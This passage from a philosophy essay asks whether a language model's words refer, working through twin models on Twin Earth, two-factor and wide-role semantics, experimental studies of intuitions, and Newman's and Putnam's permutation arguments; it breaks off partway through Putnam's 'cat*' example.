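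The arthritis case adds a pair of situations that differ only in how other people use a word, and this difference affects the patient's thoughts as well as his words. It is also the most disputed of the cases. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, reports that many philosophers doubt whether anyone can believe they have arthritis in the thigh, since arthritis is by definition a disease of the joints. Critics cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey suggest that the patient has his own notion, perhaps "tharthritis", in both communities. The argument about models doesn't need the arthritis case, because the water and elm cases don't depend on a speaker who misunderstands a definition.

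### Twin models

For language models, the argument goes like this:

1. There could be twin models, with identical weights, one trained on text from Earth and the other on text from Twin Earth.
2. Twin models share every narrow role, including that of "water".
3. "Water" refers to H₂O in one model's outputs and to XYZ in the other's.
4. So a word's narrow role does not fix its referent.

*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) describes a closely related case, in which two physically identical beings, one on each planet, think and use language but have no senses. One refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ. If language models can refer at all, what they refer to might depend on their surroundings in the same way.

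A tiny example shows how two planets could produce the same model. Suppose that all the text on each planet consists of four sentences:

- People drink water.
- Rain is water.
- Lakes hold water.
- Water is wet.

A very simple model predicts each word from the one before it. In its training text, "water" ends a sentence three times and comes before "is" once, so after "water" the model assigns a probability of 3/4 to stopping and 1/4 to "is". After "is", it assigns 1/2 to "water" and 1/2 to "wet". The model can also generate a new sentence, "Rain is wet". It starts with "rain" a quarter of the time, always continues with "is", and then picks "wet" half the time, so the sentence has a probability of 1/4 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/8. The word counts on Twin Earth are the same, so the model there generates "Rain is wet" with the same probability. The sentence is true on both planets, though a different liquid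 makes it true on each.

The same point holds for neural networks, although they don't get their weights by counting. Suppose one weight, *w*, controls the probability *p* of stopping after "water", by the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). A random number generator calculates the starting weight from a *seed*, so the same seed always gives the same start, say *w* = 0.5, which makes *p* about 0.62. Suppose also that each training step adds 0.75 − *p* to *w*, where 0.75 is the true frequency. The weight then moves to 0.63, then to 0.73, and finally settles near 1.10, where *p* is 0.75. This calculation uses only the seed, the sentences and the rule for changing the weight. All three are the same on both planets, so the weights match at every step.

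A model with a trillion weights needs far more arithmetic, but the liquid in the lakes doesn't enter into that arithmetic either. (In practice, two training runs can drift apart because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Engineers can prevent this, at some cost in speed.)

The premise that twins share every narrow role is easier to defend for language models than for people. Human bodies contain water, so a person with XYZ in their cells is not an exact duplicate of anyone on Earth. Dierig notes that Burge avoided this problem by using aluminium instead of water in the example. A language model's weights are numbers, so two models can have exactly the same weights.

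Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a more extreme version, in which the people who write the training text speak English*, a language with English syntax but a wildly different interpretation. They argue that if the statistics of the text stay the same, the model would plausibly learn exactly the same weights. They conclude that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that go along with making sense in English, not to whether their outputs do make sense.

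English* also supports the possibility of twin models, but it requires us to assume more than Twin Earth does. If "water" meant trumpets in English*, its speakers would need some reason to write "People drink water" as often as English speakers do. Reinterpreting "drink" and all the other words might supply a reason, but such a community is hard to imagine. People on Twin Earth write "People drink water" because they get thirsty and drink the stuff they call "water", so their texts resemble Earth's without any great coincidence.

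Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) write in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that inferences clearly aren't enough to determine reference, because speakers on Earth and Twin Earth associate the same inferences with "water" and yet refer to different things. Their claim is about people, and one might worry that "water" in a model's outputs refers to nothing at all, as Bender and Koller would say of a model that has only seen text. The premise about different referents would then be false for models, but this wouldn't help the role theorist, because a model could then have the whole narrow role of "water" without any referent. If twin models are possible, a role theorist who wants roles to fix referents has to say that "water" refers to the same thing in both models' outputs.

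### Would the two planets produce the same text?

Today's models learn from modern text, which includes many statements that water is H₂O, whereas the text on Twin Earth would include many statements that water is XYZ. Models trained on the two collections would answer "What is water made of?" differently, so they wouldn't be twins, and a role theorist could say that this difference explains why their words have different referents.

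The two models can differ slightly without undermining the argument. One misprint in a Twin Earth cookbook would change the weights slightly, but nobody would say that the misprint is why "water" refers to XYZ there. It is enough if the models share every part of the word's role that could bear on which liquid it refers to. But the part of the role that involves chemistry does bear on this, which is a problem for the argument.

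One solution is to leave out the chemistry, either by training a model only on texts from before 1750 or by removing every passage that mentions what water is made of. In a similar case of Putnam's, Twin Earth's pots and pans are made of molybdenum, and the words "aluminum" and "molybdenum" are switched. Metallurgists could easily tell the two metals apart, but most speakers couldn't, and Putnam argues that even these speakers refer to different metals on the two planets. A model trained only on what they write would be in the same position. But it would be poorly informed, and a role theorist might reply that a richer role would do better at determining what its words refer to.

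Another solution is to have Twin Earth's chemists write "H₂O" for XYZ and use "hydrogen" and "oxygen" for its ingredients. But then the stuff they call "hydrogen" must burn, weigh about a sixteenth as much per atom as the stuff they call "oxygen", and do everything else that the textbooks describe. The more detail the texts contain, the more alike the two liquids have to be, until it is no longer clear that they are different kinds of liquid. For well-studied substances, this is a serious objection to the Twin Earth argument.

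Using names in the Twin Earth argument avoids the objection that a difference in chemistry would show up in the texts. Suppose that Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, with H₂O in its lakes and a city called "Paris" on a river called "the Seine". If its newspapers report that Paris has flooded, the report is about their Paris, not ours. The two planets' texts could match to the last letter, including all the chemistry, and "Paris" would still refer to different cities. No scientific discovery would make the texts diverge, because the planets are exactly alike. Adding a description such as "the capital of France" doesn't settle which city is meant, since "France" also refers to a different country on each planet.

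Differences that nobody has noticed can also restore the argument. Until the 1990s, zoologists treated the common pipistrelle, a small European bat, as a single species. It turned out to be two, which call at different pitches. Before then, a planet with only one of the two species might have produced much the same books about pipistrelles. There may be other kinds that people understand today about as well as they understood water in 1750, though nobody can identify them yet.

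### Is XYZ water?

Someone might accept that there could be twin models but insist that "water" refers to the same thing in the outputs of both. Perhaps the word just means "colourless, transparent, drinkable liquid that boils at 100 degrees", and so covers both H₂O and XYZ, whoever uses it. Dierig considers this objection. Burge replied that he wouldn't argue that XYZ isn't water, because the claim was "pretty obvious, pretty widely shared" and stronger than any argument for it. This reply gives little reason to agree to anyone who doesn't already find the claim obvious.

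Putnam argues that "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the local samples, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several doubts about this argument. Eddy Zemach questions whether pointing at water in 1750 could have picked out H₂O in particular, and says Putnam merely stipulates that it did. D. H. Mellor adds that people choose specimens to fit what they already know about a kind, so the specimens can hardly fix the word's use.

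The phrase "same liquid" is also a problem. Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's view that kinds have essences, and *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that without essences he can't support his own judgement about Twin Earth or keep a single, general notion of sameness for substances. In heavy water, for example, each hydrogen atom has an extra neutron. Heavy water's formula is H₂O if one ignores that difference, but an animal that drank nothing else could die. Whether it is the same liquid as ordinary water seems to depend on why one is asking.

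These doubts are reasonable for "water", but they don't extend to many other words. Nobody thinks that "elm" applies to beeches, or that "Paris" refers to two cities at once. The disputed claim is that narrow roles fix referents in general, so one word is enough to refute it.

It might also be indeterminate which liquid the word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen mention, following a reviewer, that a model may belong to many speech communities at once because its training text comes from so many places. That could make its reference quite indeterminate, although they think the same is true of people on a smaller scale. But if the narrow role of "water" leaves open whether the word refers to H₂O or XYZ, the role does not fix the referent, which is what the argument was meant to show.

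### What people say about Twin Earth

Burge's remark that the judgement is widely shared is something one can check. It is certainly standard among philosophers of language, according to *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021). To find out about everyone else, Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2017), in *Water is and is not H2O*, gave 600 people recruited online a story about something on Twin Earth that looked and behaved just like water, gold or a tiger but had a different inner nature. Participants could say that it was water (or gold, or a tiger), that it was not, or that it was in one sense but in another sense, thinking about what it really means to be water, it was not. These are the answers of the participants who read about a perfect lookalike and passed two comprehension checks:

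| Kind | Yes in one sense, no in another | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 54% | 25% | 21% |
| Gold | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| Tigers | 42% | 37% | 21% |

Only a quarter gave Putnam's answer about water. When the liquid also looked different from water and wasn't drinkable, 81% said it wasn't water.

In another experiment, Tobia and colleagues found that people were less willing to count the lookalike as the real thing when the story involved a university science exam than when it involved a town's rules, for example on building home pools. A similar effect appeared among 193 graduate students who read about genetically modified salmon, so the effect probably isn't just due to carelessness. But these students also read that the difference was immaterial outside science, which may have influenced some of their answers.

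Other experiments have given different results. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) found that both appearance and underlying nature affect people's judgements, which vary by degree with how similar a new sample is to familiar ones. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports a study of 600 people, using three sets of questions, that did not confirm that words like "water" have two meanings. Its results fit a view close to Putnam's, that only the underlying nature matters. The wording of the questions may account for some of the disagreement, since people offered "in one sense yes, in another no" may choose it as the safe answer.

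Koch and Wiegmann, in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, used variants of Twin Earth in which speakers constantly apply "water" or "salt" to a different kind from the original one. Participants tended to judge that the word had come to refer to the new kind. If these judgments are right, the first samples of a liquid don't permanently fix what its name refers to.

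These studies threaten the argument less than they may seem to. Most of them ask whether the liquid on Twin Earth is water, which is a question about the participants' own word, but the argument needs a claim about what the word refers to when someone on Twin Earth uses it. Even if Tobia and colleagues are right that "water" has two senses, XYZ is not water in one of them. In that sense, the word refers to different liquids on the two planets, and the inferential role the twins share does not explain why. Only the 21% who said that the liquid simply was water rejected Putnam's judgement outright. Tobia and colleagues also acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether ordinary judgements are evidence about reference at all.

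### Do words refer to outside things at all?

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, make a more radical objection, arguing that reference to things in the outside world is the wrong notion for a theory of meaning. Putnam's approach suits names and words for natural kinds, they say, but these are a narrow class. The history of "democracy" or "love" doesn't begin with an object, and "here" needs a speaker who is somewhere. On their view, a word works more like an instruction to a person's mind, and it leads to a concept rather than a thing in the world.

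One of Baggio and Murphy's arguments is about two men, John and James, who are hunting each other. It might be accurate to say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. If both sentences were about a single event in the outside world, that event would have to be both skilful and not skilful. They infer that the contradiction arises from how people think and not from the event. But one could also say that there were two chases, one by each man, so the example doesn't settle the question.

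If words don't refer to things in the world, twin models' words can't differ in what they refer to. But Baggio and Murphy want to keep some connection between a model's text and the world. They warn that if an AI-written biography of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano weren't about anyone, people couldn't say which parts of it were true. They suggest that the text is *about* Peano, just as it would be if a person had written it, even though neither the model nor its words refer to him.

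The same problem arises for aboutness. Suppose that twin models trained on texts from before 1750 both guess that water is made of exactly two elements. The guess is right on Earth but wrong on Twin Earth if XYZ is made of three. The models have the same inner states and write the same sentence, so something else must make one guess true and the other false. Baggio and Murphy might reply that we judge a sentence true or false according to our own internal models of the world, as they say about a false sentence about Peano. But in 1750 nobody's internal model included the composition of water, and the guess would still have been right on Earth. Checking a model's outputs against the facts requires some relation between its words and the world, whether or not we call it reference.

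### Not sufficient, but perhaps necessary

The argument is strong for names and for words like "elm", but more open to dispute for "water". If it is sound, a narrow role is not *sufficient* for reference, since two words can have the same narrow role and different referents. This does not count against wide roles, because the wide role of "water" differs between people who see and drink different liquids. The argument leaves open whether some narrow role is *necessary* for reference. Twin models can't settle that, because their words have the same narrow roles. Settling it would require cases where the narrow roles differ, or are missing, and the referent stays the same.

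Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a speaker may have to draw some inferences in order to refer. Even someone who can't tell elms from beeches will infer "This is a tree" from "This is an elm". If a man thought elm was a soft cheese and inferred it would go well with crackers, one might doubt that he was talking about elms. But the requirement can't be very strict. Putnam believed almost nothing about elms that he didn't also believe about beeches, and if Burge is right, the patient in his example had beliefs about arthritis despite getting its definition wrong.

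Mandelkern and Linzen add that language models should not find a requirement of this kind hard to meet, since they learn the connections between words. A model trained only on text can still infer that an elm is a tree. If its word "elm" does not refer to elms, that is probably not because it makes too few inferences.

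## Two repairs: adding a causal factor or widening the role

If twin models make the same inferences with "water" but refer to different liquids, something outside the models must account for the difference. Role theorists can keep roles narrow and add a separate relation between words and things, or they can widen the role to include the liquid.

### Role plus a relation to the world

In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore sort theories of meaning into two kinds. In the first kind, "dog" means what it does because of its connection with dogs, and in the second, because of its connections with other words. Connections with things can't explain Frege's example of the morning star and the evening star, and connections between words can't explain the twins in Putnam's Twin Earth example.

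Block uses both kinds of connection. On this *two-factor theory*, a sentence has a narrow role and, separately, truth conditions, which are the circumstances that would make it true. In the 1998 encyclopedia article, Block shows how each factor can vary while the other stays the same. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same truth conditions, because the names refer to one man, but they have different roles. "Water is more greenish than bluish" has the same role for a speaker on Earth and a double on Twin Earth, but its truth depends on a different liquid for each. The two-factor theorist gives up the first of the three claims that can't all be true, and holds that a word's role is only part of its meaning.

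Narrow roles are still useful for explaining what people do. Block imagines that his trousers are on fire and that he is standing beside a swimming pool, thinking that water puts out fires. A double on Twin Earth has the same thought about XYZ, and both jump in. It would be odd to explain the jumps differently just because the pools hold different liquids. Similarly, if twin models both tell someone with a burning sleeve to use water, the same weights explain both answers.

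Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", which is to assume that if you take away a word's relation to the world, what remains is still a kind of meaning. Taking colour away from redness, for example, doesn't leave a colourless sort of redness. Block replies that the label doesn't matter, and that we can call a narrow role a *determinant* of meaning instead. This is a fair defence of the two-factor theory, but it is less help to those who say that a text-only model's words have meaning because they have the right roles. On the two-factor theory, such a model may have only one of the two factors.

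Block doesn't say exactly what the other ingredient is. A causal theory of reference might supply it, and cases like Burge's arthritis patient might require a third, social factor. So we can't use the two-factor theory to determine what any particular word refers to until we combine it with another theory.

### Does the role choose the relation?

Block does, however, think that a word's role determines what *kind* of relation to the world it needs. His argument uses Kripke's story in which Moses was really a travelling Egyptian fig merchant who made up the tales about the bulrushes and the burning bush. Most people would conclude that Moses existed but didn't do what the Bible says. Block thinks this reaction reflects how names function in people's thinking. People apply a name to whoever has the right causal connection to it, even if that person fits none of the stories. If names had functioned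 like descriptions, the right conclusion would have been that Moses never existed.

One has to be careful with such reactions. Block recalls that some philosophers once found it odd to say "I just drank a glass of H₂O", presumably because the sentence mixes scientific and everyday words. But the general idea is plausible, and it explains why doing the right job is enough to make something a stamp but, if Putnam is right, not enough to make it water.

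A language model could learn this difference from text, because people write about things that turn out not to be what they seemed. Its narrow role for "water" might then be the role of a word whose referent depends on a causal link to samples. But a role can require such a link without supplying one. Block accepts this and holds that the role determines the nature of reference but not the referent.

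Toribio (1997), in *Twin Pleas*, thinks this leaves out what matters most, because a role that determines which theory of reference is correct for a word doesn't explain how a thinker's ability to tell things apart connects the thinker with the referent. The complaint is reasonable against the theory as Block left it, but it doesn't show that a better account of the second factor couldn't fill the gap.

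### Narrow content as a function

If a word's role determines which relation matters, then the role and the surroundings together determine a referent. So one can model what the twins share as a function from surroundings to referents, called *narrow content*. In the original puzzle, a word with role *r* had the referent *g*(*f*(*r*)), so the same role always gave the same referent. If *n* is the function that goes with the role and *e* is the surroundings, the referent is now *n*(*e*), which can differ between twins because *e* differs.

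| Surroundings (*e*) | Referent of "water", *n*(*e*) | "Water is H₂O" |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | H₂O | True |
| Twin Earth | XYZ | False |
| A planet with some third liquid | The third liquid | False |

*Inferentialism, Australian-Style* (Chalmers 2021) gives a more exact version and calls the function a *primary intension*. To find its value, we first describe a way the world might be, using a limited basic vocabulary that doesn't include "water". Then we ask what an ideal reasoner could work out about water without further evidence, assuming the description is true. If the description has XYZ as the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes, the reasoner should conclude that water is XYZ. Roughly, then, the function picks out the main clear, drinkable liquid in the surroundings.

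This differs from asking what *would have been* water if things had gone differently. Someone on Earth who discovers that the lakes have contained XYZ all along should say that water is XYZ. But someone who knows that the lakes contain H₂O, and imagines that they had contained XYZ instead, should say that they would have contained no water. A second function, the *secondary intension*, covers these "what if" cases. The theory is called "two-dimensional" because it uses both functions. According to Chalmers's *Two-Dimensionalism and Inferentialism*, the role determines the primary intension, which together with the surroundings determines the referent. The referent and the role then determine the secondary intension.

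Twin models would share the primary intension of "water", but each model's word would have a referent only once we specified that model's surroundings. However, Chalmers points out that inference connects mental states with one another, while truth requires a connection between mind and world. The definition therefore needs some basic words whose content comes from something other than inference, such as perception. Chalmers calls these words *anchors*, and speculates that they include words for experiences, words for observable features, and words like "I".

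That is a problem for a text-only model. The function for "water" relies on words such as "clear", "drink" and "lake". If none of the model's words has an anchor, the function only links words to other words and does not pick out a liquid.

Block's version may do better here. Suppose the function for "water" is roughly "whatever liquid has the right causal connection with uses of this word". Such a liquid can exist even if the model doesn't understand that phrase or any other, because the phrase is the theorist's description of how the model's word works. So a text-only model could have such narrow content, but whether its word also has a referent depends entirely on what counts as the right causal connection.

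### What are a text-only model's surroundings?

With a person, it is usually obvious which surroundings count. A cook learned the word "water", uses it and drinks the liquid in the same sort of place. For a text-only model, these places can differ. Suppose engineers copy a model trained on Earth's texts to a data centre on Twin Earth, where XYZ cools the chips. A Twin Earth resident asks it whether water boils at 100 degrees, and it outputs "yes". There are at least three candidates for *e*: the surroundings of the computer, of the user, and of the people who wrote the training texts.

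The liquid in the cooling pipes seems irrelevant. It keeps the computer running, but the model would give the same answer if fans did the job. The user's location matters for some words, such as "here" in a question about the nearest pool. It is less plausible that it determines what "water" refers to in the model's answer. If someone takes an encyclopedia printed on Earth to Twin Earth, its article on water doesn't become an article about XYZ. (The user may well misunderstand it, as the user may misunderstand the model.)

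That leaves the writers' surroundings. The writers drank, boiled and swam in H₂O, which is why they wrote the sentences that shaped the model's weights. This is the two-factor theorist's best answer, but it relies on a chain of word use from the writers to the model, and the two-factor theory doesn't itself show that a model can join such a chain.

### What keeps the two factors matched?

Splitting meaning into two factors raises the question of how they are connected. Block reports an objection from Fodor and Lepore that the two-factor theory seems to allow a sentence to have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" and yet be true if and only if 3 is a prime number, even though nobody would know what to make of such a sentence.

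Fodor had earlier argued that the theory leads to contradiction. As Senor (1992) explains in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, the argument concerns the thought that someone on Twin Earth would express with "Water is wet". Because of its causes, the thought is true if XYZ is wet. But it has the same role as an Earth speaker's thought that water is wet, so if roles determine truth conditions, it should be true if *water* is wet, and one thought would have two different truth conditions. Fodor added that a thought's causes might even give it the truth condition that dogs are animals while its role gives it the truth condition that grass is purple.

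Senor replies that the contradiction arises only if the role provides a truth condition on its own, which two-factor theorists deny. If each factor did provide one, the theory would be hopeless anyway, because the two would either conflict or always agree, making one of them redundant. This reply answers the charge of contradiction, but it still seems possible for a role and a truth condition to be badly matched.

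Block replies that the theory places no restriction on which roles go with which truth conditions, and that everyone who believes in both has to ask what the restrictions are. That is true, but it leaves the question unanswered. The question matters because people's beliefs generally help them get what they want and, as Toribio argues, we need truth to explain that success. If roles and truth conditions were unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence that people who believe "There's water in the bottle" so often quench their thirst.

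A natural explanation is that the same dealings with the world produce both factors. People drink water, spill it and watch it freeze. These encounters connect the word "water" with the liquid and also teach people what they can infer when something is called "water". Someone who inferred "It's safe to drink" from "It's petrol" and drank it would get sick, which would give them reason to stop making that inference.

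A text-only model never gets this kind of correction, so it is easy to construct a mismatch between the role and the referent of one of its words. Suppose a program swaps "water" and "petrol" throughout the training texts. The model learns to write "People drink petrol", and its word "petrol" has the role that "water" has for everyone else. If the word refers to petrol, as an English reader would assume, its role and referent are badly matched and the sentence is false. If it refers to water, which is what the writers were writing about, they match perfectly and the sentence is true, although an English reader who acted on it could die.

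So the factors stay matched if the relation that determines the referent also helped to produce the role. The two-factor theory doesn't include this condition, but a two-factor theorist can add it. The condition also gives some further support to the idea that the writers' surroundings are the relevant ones for determining what a text-only model's words refer to.

### Letting the role reach the liquid

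Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) conceptual role semantics*, uses a single factor, the wide role. In a passage that Block quotes, Harman says that part of what makes something the concept of red is its involvement in the perception of red objects in the external world, and that part of what makes something the concept of danger is how it figures in thoughts that affect action. These roles are much like Sellars's moves from perception into language and from language into action, except that Harman counts the perceived object, such as a tomato, as part of the move.

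On this view, seeing and drinking H₂O is part of the role of "water" on Earth, and seeing and drinking XYZ is part of its role on Twin Earth. The speakers no longer share a role, so it isn't puzzling that they refer to different liquids. Harman can keep the claims that role fixes meaning and that meaning fixes reference by rejecting the claim that two speakers can share a role but differ in reference.

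For the role to be wide, the move into language has to begin with the liquid. If it begins at the eye, with a pattern of light, the role is still narrow, because H₂O and XYZ reflect light in the same way.

### Cameras, tools and robots

The same is true of models that process images. A photograph reaches a model as a grid of numbers for colour and brightness, and photographs of lakes on the two planets could produce identical grids. So there could be twin models trained on images and captions as well as text. Adding images defeats the Twin Earth argument only if we count what was photographed as part of what determines reference.

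A camera does add a way to connect words with particular things. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, reports Anders Søgaard's view that learning words by pointing remains crucial to understanding language, even though models are better than people at many other language games. Someone can hold a glass up to a camera and say "This is water", and the model can then distinguish water from milk, which Bender and Koller's octopus couldn't do.

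Being able to tell things apart isn't enough to have a concept either. A thermostat responds differently to warm and cold rooms but has no concept of cold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this comparison to argue that having a concept of red also requires knowing, for example, that red things aren't blue. Unlike the thermostat, a language model with a camera can make such inferences, and it can also respond to things, which the octopus can't.

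Some tools can extend a model's role in a similar way. A search engine gives the model more text, so any connection with water still depends on what somebody wrote. But suppose a model can read a thermometer in a tank and control the heater. When the reading reaches 100 degrees, the model writes "The water is boiling" and switches off the heater. What the model writes then depends on the liquid in the tank and also affects it.

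Language models can also control bodies, and Anthropic lists robotics among the uses for Claude Fable 5.2. When a model steers a robot to fetch a glass of water on request, it moves from words to suitable action, as Sellars's moves out of language require, and the water itself is part of the move. But if the robot is only simulated, what it picks up is a pattern in a computer's memory, so the model's words gain no new connection with solid objects. A wide-role theorist wouldn't want to say that the model's word "floor" comes to refer to part of a computer program while the simulation runs. To avoid this, the theorist has to explain why only some of the things a model deals with count towards the role of its words.

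### Moving a model to Twin Earth

Block raises this difficulty for Harman by imagining a traveller from Earth who lands in a sea of XYZ on Twin Earth and radios home, "Surrounded by water." The traveller is seeing and touching XYZ, so the wide role of "water" seems to include XYZ at that moment, which would make the message true. Putnam would say it is false, and Harman agrees. Harman replies that a word's role depends on the *normal* context, meaning the substance the traveller normally uses the word for.

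Suppose a model with a camera has spent three years on Earth describing what it sees. Its owners then move it to Twin Earth, where it looks at a lake and writes "That's water." On the first day this is a mistake, as the traveller's message was, but would it always remain one?

If the model's weights stay fixed and it has no memory of earlier conversations, there is a good case that its word "water" goes on referring to H₂O on Twin Earth. Every day is in effect its first day there. It uses the word just as it did when it left Earth, and everything it learned about water still comes from Earth. One could instead count uses and take the word to refer to whichever liquid the model has applied it to most. If the model describes lakes and puddles at a steady rate, that liquid will be XYZ after just over three years on Twin Earth. But it would be strange for the referent to change on that day, since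 nothing about how the model uses the word would have changed.

The case is different if the engineers keep training the model on what its camera records. Eventually, XYZ may have had more influence than H₂O on how the model uses "water". Koch and Wiegmann found that people also tend to judge that a word's referent can change when speakers constantly apply it to a new kind. Yet the change in referent needn't show up in the weights. Suppose a copy of the model left on Earth happens to receive exactly the same images and text. Both copies will change in the same way. If "water" has a new referent in one copy but not in the other, the only difference between them is what produced their data.

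A gradual change also causes trouble for the model's inferences. Suppose it stores the note "The water in the lake was at 4 degrees" on Earth and, years later on Twin Earth, "The water in the lake is at 9 degrees". It concludes that the water is warmer here. If "water" has changed its referent between the two notes, the conclusion mixes up two liquids, like an argument that uses "bank" first for a river's edge and then for a business. The model couldn't detect the mistake by checking its reasoning. Perhaps it is best to say that during the transition the word refers partly to each liquid and doesn't switch at any exact moment.

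The two-factor theory faces the same difficulty, because it needs to specify *e* for the moved model, just as the wide-role theory needs to specify what is normal. In both cases, the plausible answer depends on which liquid shaped and sustains the model's use of the word, not simply on which one is in front of its camera.

### A causal theory under another name?

Block suspects that wide roles are just the two-factor theory in disguise. To deal with the traveller, Harman brings in normal contexts. To explain how people who can't tell elms from beeches still refer to elms, he includes the role that "elm" has in the minds of experts. Someone can also refer to Aristotle after overhearing a conversation and misunderstanding most of it, and to explain this, it seems that Harman would have to extend the role through other speakers and back into the past. Causal theories of reference use these same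 devices. Block says that cutting a wide role off at the skin leaves a narrow role, and that if the part removed is a familiar theory of reference, the disagreement is merely verbal.

One way to test the charge is to check whether inferences still help determine the referent once the causal links are in place, and to some extent they do. When a model is given a camera image of a lake and writes "water", the liquid, the lake, its surface, the light and the camera's lens all help cause the word. The causal links alone don't determine which of these the word refers to. The model's inferences help, because it also writes that water fills kettles, that people drink it and that it freezes. Those sentences aren't true of a lens or a beam of light, and since kettles contain water too, the word can't refer only to the lake.

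But narrow roles can do this too, so it gives Harman no advantage over Block. And no such inference will distinguish H₂O from XYZ. For that, both theories rely on which liquid the word is causally linked to. So Block's charge is largely right as far as reference is concerned.

The theories still differ over what twins have in common. A two-factor theorist says that the twins' words share a separate, narrow part of their meaning, and Block notes that Harman's account isn't committed to any such part. With people, it is hard to say where that part would end, whether at the skin, the retina or somewhere in the brain. A language model has a much clearer boundary, since engineers can record every number that goes in and every token that comes out. They can also copy everything inside the boundary and run it elsewhere. If a text-only model later gets a camera, a two-factor theorist can say that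 its words keep the narrow part of their meaning and gain a new relation to the world.

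## Whether matching structure can single out referents

The two-factor theory and wide roles both add the liquid itself to the narrow role. A bolder role theorist could say that nothing needs adding, because a large enough web of inferences fits the world in only one way. The word "water" is connected to "ice", "salt", "rust", "fish" and thousands of other words. Perhaps only one thing in the world is related to ice, salt, rust and fish as the word "water" is related to those words. Piantadosi and Hill express a similar hope when they say that having the right relations between concepts lets a person work out the reference. On this view, the speakers of 1750 knew too little chemistry for their word to fit only one liquid, and the word is more likely to do so for a model trained on a vast amount of modern text.

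A map of the London Underground with all the names removed shows how matching structure can single out referents. Only one station on it has six lines, so that one must be King's Cross St Pancras, and you could name most of the others by working outwards from there. This works because you already know that the dots stand for stations and the lines for railway lines, whereas a text-only model starts without that kind of information.

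### Newman's objection

A dispute about physics showed why the key matters. Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, much as a blind person can learn from a description how the parts of a picture fit together. Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that if Russell were right, we would know almost nothing about that world except how many things it contains.

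The reply depends on what it means for two systems to have the same structure. They do if there is a *structural match* between them, which is a one-to-one pairing of their members such that two members of one system stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the other system's relation. Suppose someone draws a dot for each guest at a party and joins two dots with a line exactly when those guests know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the party, even though a dot isn't like a person and a line isn't like knowing someone.

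A model's text might use "heavier than" to order three phrases, "the melon", "the apple" and "the grape". Three identical buttons in a drawer can match this structure. We can pair each phrase with a different button and define a relation *R* that holds from the melon button to each of the others, from the apple button to the grape button, and between no other pairs. *R* then puts the buttons in the same order as "heavier than" puts the phrases, although the buttons all weigh the same. Any three objects would do, so the match shows only that the drawer contains enough things. Newman shows that the same is true of any structure, however complicated.

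Newman considers the objection that *R* isn't a real relation because it is only a list of pairs. He calls a relation *fictitious* if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. But we can easily find a relation that isn't fictitious in this sense. If we stick the labels A, B and C on the buttons, "has an earlier label than" puts them in the right order. That relation seems unimportant, but excluding it would require a standard of importance, and Newman saw no way to apply one to relations when we know only which things they connect.

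Newman concluded that Russell had to allow that we know at least one relation directly, such as the relation between events that happen next to each other. Someone with a map of the Underground has this kind of knowledge, because they already know what it is for a railway line to connect two stations. But if none of a language model's words have referents to begin with, "connect" and "next to" need referents too.

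### Permuting the referents

Putnam made a related argument about words in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). The argument starts with the correct referents and shuffles them. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating it, apart from some mathematical detail.

Suppose the world contains only a melon, an apple and a grape, listed from heaviest to lightest, and only the grape is green. Let φ be the *permutation*, or reshuffling, that sends the melon to the apple, the apple to the grape and the grape to the melon. We now let each name refer to the object φ sends its usual referent to, so "the melon" refers to the apple. This change alone would make many sentences false, so we also adjust the other words. "Heavier than" now applies to φ(*x*) and φ(*y*) exactly when *x* is heavier than *y*.

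| Expression | Usually applies to | Now applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "the melon" | the melon | the apple |
| "the apple" | the apple | the grape |
| "the grape" | the grape | the melon |
| "is green" | the grape | the melon |
| "is heavier than" | melon and apple, apple and grape, melon and grape | apple and grape, grape and melon, apple and melon |

"The melon is heavier than the apple" is now about the apple and the grape, in that order, and is still true because that pair is in the last column. "The grape is heavier than the melon" is now about the melon and the apple, and is still false because that pair isn't in the column. "The grape is green" is still true because it is now about the melon, the only thing "green" now applies to.

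Williams (2005) gives a general proof in *The Inscrutability of Reference*. Let φ be a function from objects to objects that reaches each object exactly once, and write |*c*| for the usual referent of a name *c*. On the new scheme, *c* refers to φ(|*c*|), and a predicate *P* applies to φ(*x*) and φ(*y*) if and only if it applies to *x* and *y* on the usual scheme. So *Pcd* is true on the new scheme if and only if *P* applies to |*c*| and |*d*| on the usual scheme, which is also the condition for *Pcd* to be true on the usual scheme. Sentences built with "and" or "not" keep their truth values too, because these depend only on the truth of their parts. Sentences with "every" and "some" also keep theirs, because φ reaches each object exactly once.

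Adding inferences does not rule out any assignment of names to objects, because we can reinterpret the other words to match. With three named objects, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign the names, and five of them are wrong. With ten objects, 3,628,799 are wrong. If the model also learns to write "The grape fits on a teaspoon", we can reinterpret "fits on" and "teaspoon" too, so every wrong assignment remains consistent with the text.

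Someone might reply that the new scheme only gets the right results because of how things happen to be. Surely "The melon is heavier than the apple" *would* have been false if the melon had been tiny, whatever the weights of apples and grapes? But we can make the adjustment separately for each way the world might have been, and Williams proves that every sentence then keeps its truth value in all of them. Putnam had shown how this could work with "A cat is on a mat". He defined two new words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", for three kinds of situation:

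- If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are trees.
- If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, cats\* are cats and mats\* are mats.
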